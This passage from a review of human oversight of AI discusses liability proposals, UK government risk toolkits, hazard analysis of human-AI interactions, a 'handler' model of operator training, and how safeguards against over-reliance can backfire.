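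Htin would settle some of this in advance by treating a deployer as in breach of its duty if it gave staff no training in how the system fails, or if it used an opaque system in high-stakes work without aids such as saliency maps, which show the data the system weighed most heavily. The case for failure training is reasonable but lacks direct evidence. Saliency maps are a poor choice for a legal minimum, because most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed the wrong suggestions even though they had a similar display.

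Developers would also carry more of the burden. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would take some pressure off the overseer. But a developer can fully follow a standard and still deliver a system that nobody can supervise at the pace its customers need.

### The UK government's toolkit for "hidden" risks

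A regulator usually sees evidence after an organisation has chosen a system. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) sets out a procedure for finding problems before and during a system's introduction. Behavioural scientists at the Cabinet Office wrote it while introducing Assist, a generative AI tool for government communications staff.

They use the term "hidden" risks for the unintended results of ordinary decisions, which nobody notices until they cause serious trouble. In one of their invented examples, a manager called Sarah uses AI to score job applications. Her employer requires her to check the scores but has made the training optional. Each score comes with a plausible reason, and Sarah assumes that her employer would not supply an unreliable tool, so she leaves the scores unchanged. If every manager does the same, a bias in the software affects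 all the organisation's hiring.

The toolkit sorts such risks into six categories, each with questions to prompt discussion. The prompts below are paraphrased.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | People use inaccurate or mediocre output | Will time pressure keep people from checking? |
| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for tasks it does badly | Do users know what the tool is for? |
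| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Staff or the public react badly to the tool or to what it seems to signal | Could staff see it as a threat to their jobs? |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | Use is patchy, or the tool makes work harder | Could people lose skills they would need if the tool became unavailable? |
| Ethics | The tool's use breaches rights or professional standards | How quickly would anyone notice harm? |
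| Human connection and technological overreliance | The organisation removes people from work where they matter | Does the task need something only a person can provide? |

An organisation first forms a group with varied expertise, which uses the prompts to write a long list of risks. The group ranks them by likelihood and severity, decides how to monitor and reduce the most important ones, and meets regularly to review them. The Assist team drew on surveys, interviews and anonymised samples of what early users had typed. It listed more than 100 possible risks and narrowed these to 33 priorities. The team made one member responsible for each category and met for 45 minutes every fortnight.

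The samples showed that many people were using Assist to summarise documents and draft communications plans. The team could then check whether Assist did these tasks well and, if not, decide whether to improve it. Early research also suggested that new users might doubt the tool's usefulness, so the launch publicity gave examples for different kinds of team. The procedure therefore covers acceptance as well as over-reliance.

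Government Communications sets three conditions for a useful human in the loop: relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the system without fear. Article 26 does not list time separately, though a regulator could count it as part of "support". The toolkit also warns against treating an override as a safeguard in itself. It cites research on judges reviewing algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of overrides increased bias.

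Some of the invented risks have real counterparts. In another scenario, an employee, Marco, becomes exhausted after AI takes over all his easy tasks, because those tasks had given him a rest. Banks described a similar case at the National Academies workshop, in which a call centre had automated its easier calls and the remaining work left staff more stressed and anxious.

The toolkit's effect is unknown. Government Communications credits Assist with saving thousands of hours and supporting more than 200 government organisations, but those figures are for the AI tool, and no comparison shows whether teams that use the toolkit have fewer problems. The Assist team later demoted some risks because they had not materialised or because it thought the safeguards were sufficient. If a risk never materialises, the team can't easily tell whether a safeguard prevented it or it was never likely. Assist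 helps people write, so experience with it is weak evidence about systems whose errors can kill people.

### How the wording of a risk can change its score

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a newer and broader guide. It has nine categories, including security, fairness and legal compliance, but none is specifically about over-reliance or acceptance. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5.

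The likelihood scale does not specify a period or a number of cases, so the score can depend on how a team words the risk. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights in 2003. A team that considered the danger to a single flight would put the likelihood at about 1 in 20,000 and score it 1, for a total of 5 out of 25 with the top score for impact. But at the same rate, the chance of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft during the campaign was about 86%, so a team that considered the whole campaign would reach a total of 25. Teams that use such scores need to state how many decisions each score covers.

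### Tracing a failure from interaction to safeguard

Engineers can look for these problems even earlier, before anyone has built the system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to do this. "Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project. Ding's account of Aegis shows why this could matter, since a single late meeting about requirements left no real chance to improve a confusing display.

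The method treats the person and the machine as two decision-makers, each going through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Analysts draw the two cycles side by side and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each of these points they ask whether the person might misuse the output, abuse it or stop using it. They also ask six questions about the machine:

- *Accuracy:* how likely is an acceptable answer?
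- *Bias:* do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- *Variability:* does the same input always produce the same answer?
- *Stability:* can a small change in the input greatly change the answer?
- *Uncertainty:* how does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- *Robustness:* does performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions it was designed for?

The paper's example, described in the abstract as coming from command and control, is a fictional air traffic control system. The inspiration was a real incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed an opportunity to land it sooner. In the fictional system, AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue, and the controller can accept the recommendation or use her own plan.

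| Stage of the analysis | Landing example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The AI shows the controller a new landing sequence |
| Failure | She cannot understand it in the time she has |
| Possible causes | The situation is near the limits of what the AI was designed for, or small changes in the data keep altering the sequence |
| Possible effects | She gets no help from the AI, and later either ignores it or accepts sequences she does not understand |
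| Possible safeguards | A warning near the design limits, a wider safety margin in the design, a clearer display, training, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance |

The fourth row shows that one fault can lead to either under-reliance or over-reliance, depending on how the controller reacts. Raising or lowering her trust in the system would make one of these problems worse, but making the recommendation easier to understand could reduce both.

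Larwood and colleagues also look at how one part of a system can amplify or dampen a fault in another. Suppose a light turns green above a reading of 50% and red below it. A reading that wavers between 49% and 51% will make the light flicker. Engineers can prevent this by turning the light green only above 55% and red only below 45%, a technique called hysteresis. In the landing example, the AI could display a new sequence only if it saved at least two minutes. The display would be steadier, but it could hide a one-minute improvement from a controller directing an aircraft that was running out of fuel, so the designers would need an exception for emergencies.

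Some of the safeguards are hard to build. The researchers acknowledge that a system may not be able to detect when it is near its design limits. The method also depends on an accurate diagram. It could have revealed the danger in Patriot's standby arrangement only if the analysts had known that readying a launcher in automatic mode could fire it.

The paper does not compare the method with established ways of finding hazards. A fair test would give several engineering teams the design documents of an older system whose accidents they had never heard of. Half the teams would use the new method and half an established one. The researchers would then count the known failures each group predicted, the false leads it followed and the hours it worked.

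### Training people as handlers

Operators also need to know how their particular system tends to fail, because good design will not remove every surprise. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares them to the handlers of military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but she can often sense from long experience when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine need the same familiarity, and that it matters more than a technical explanation of each output.

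Handlers would start working with the AI system while developers were still training it. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether the system was safe and lawful to use in that situation, and they could halt a strike. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

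Following research by Malle and Ullman, Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance (that it is capable and reliable) from trust in its moral qualities (that it is ethical and sincere). A targeting system that hits vehicles reliably but ignores nearby civilians deserves only the first kind of trust. One that often holds back to protect civilians may look less reliable and yet be the better choice. A single trust score would not show this difference.

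The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood points out. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, and an attacker can corrupt the data that an AI system learns from. Handlers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into different vehicles, so that the handler could accept losing a vehicle.

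Unlike a dog, an AI system can also change overnight. A software update can leave a handler with an outdated sense of how the system behaves, so she would need new practice after each major update. Cost is another obstacle. A developer might train a few military handlers alongside a new system, but could hardly do the same for every doctor in the hundreds of hospitals that buy a diagnostic program.

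Familiarity may also not make people better at catching errors. In the flight-simulator study, the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice silent failures of the automation. Wood's handlers would repeatedly see the system fail in training, whereas ordinary users of a good system mostly see it succeed. That difference makes the proposal promising, but Wood calls it a sketch and reports no trial. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning operators to the developers' training sessions or to an ordinary course of equal length, then comparing how well the two groups predict the system's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

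Wood would make handlers responsible for what their systems do, so that nobody can claim no one was in charge. Htin's concern about scapegoats applies to this proposal. It is fair to hold a handler responsible if she can refuse to use the system and has time to judge the situation. If her commander overrules her doubts, or the system acts faster than she can follow, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who put her in that position.

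### When one fix makes another problem worse

These safeguards can also interfere with each other. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, journalism, education, management and defence, and groups the risks under six headings: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of ability, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI. The risks can arise when an organisation divides up the work, while people and AI do it, when people receive feedback, and as the organisation comes to depend on the system.

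The taxonomy's main contribution is to link the risks. Someone who has to check too many outputs gets tired and starts to accept them without looking. With less practice, she loses skill and confidence, so she relies on the system even more. An organisation that addresses only the last step, for instance with a refresher course, leaves the excessive workload in place.

Ahmed and colleagues give two examples of fixes that can backfire. Detailed explanations take effort to read, so an overloaded person may accept more answers without reading them. Designs that force people to think first can reduce automation bias, but they can also add work and frustration.

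The evidence for these two effects is limited. Explanations made no significant difference to team performance in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which neither confirms nor rules out the first effect. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is in line with the second, because participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of the links in their model are largely untested.

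The warning is still useful when an organisation designs its own rules. Suppose a hospital wants evidence of human oversight, so it requires doctors to write a justification when they override the AI but not when they accept its advice. If a justification takes five minutes and acceptance takes ten seconds, the rule gives a busy doctor a reason to accept. The hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, which would take the same time whether she agreed with the AI or not.

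A hospital that introduces any such rule needs to measure the rule's side effects as well as the problem it was meant to fix. If the hospital makes doctors pause before they see the AI's answer, it should check whether they reject more wrong advice, and also whether they reject more right advice, see fewer patients or stop opening the program.
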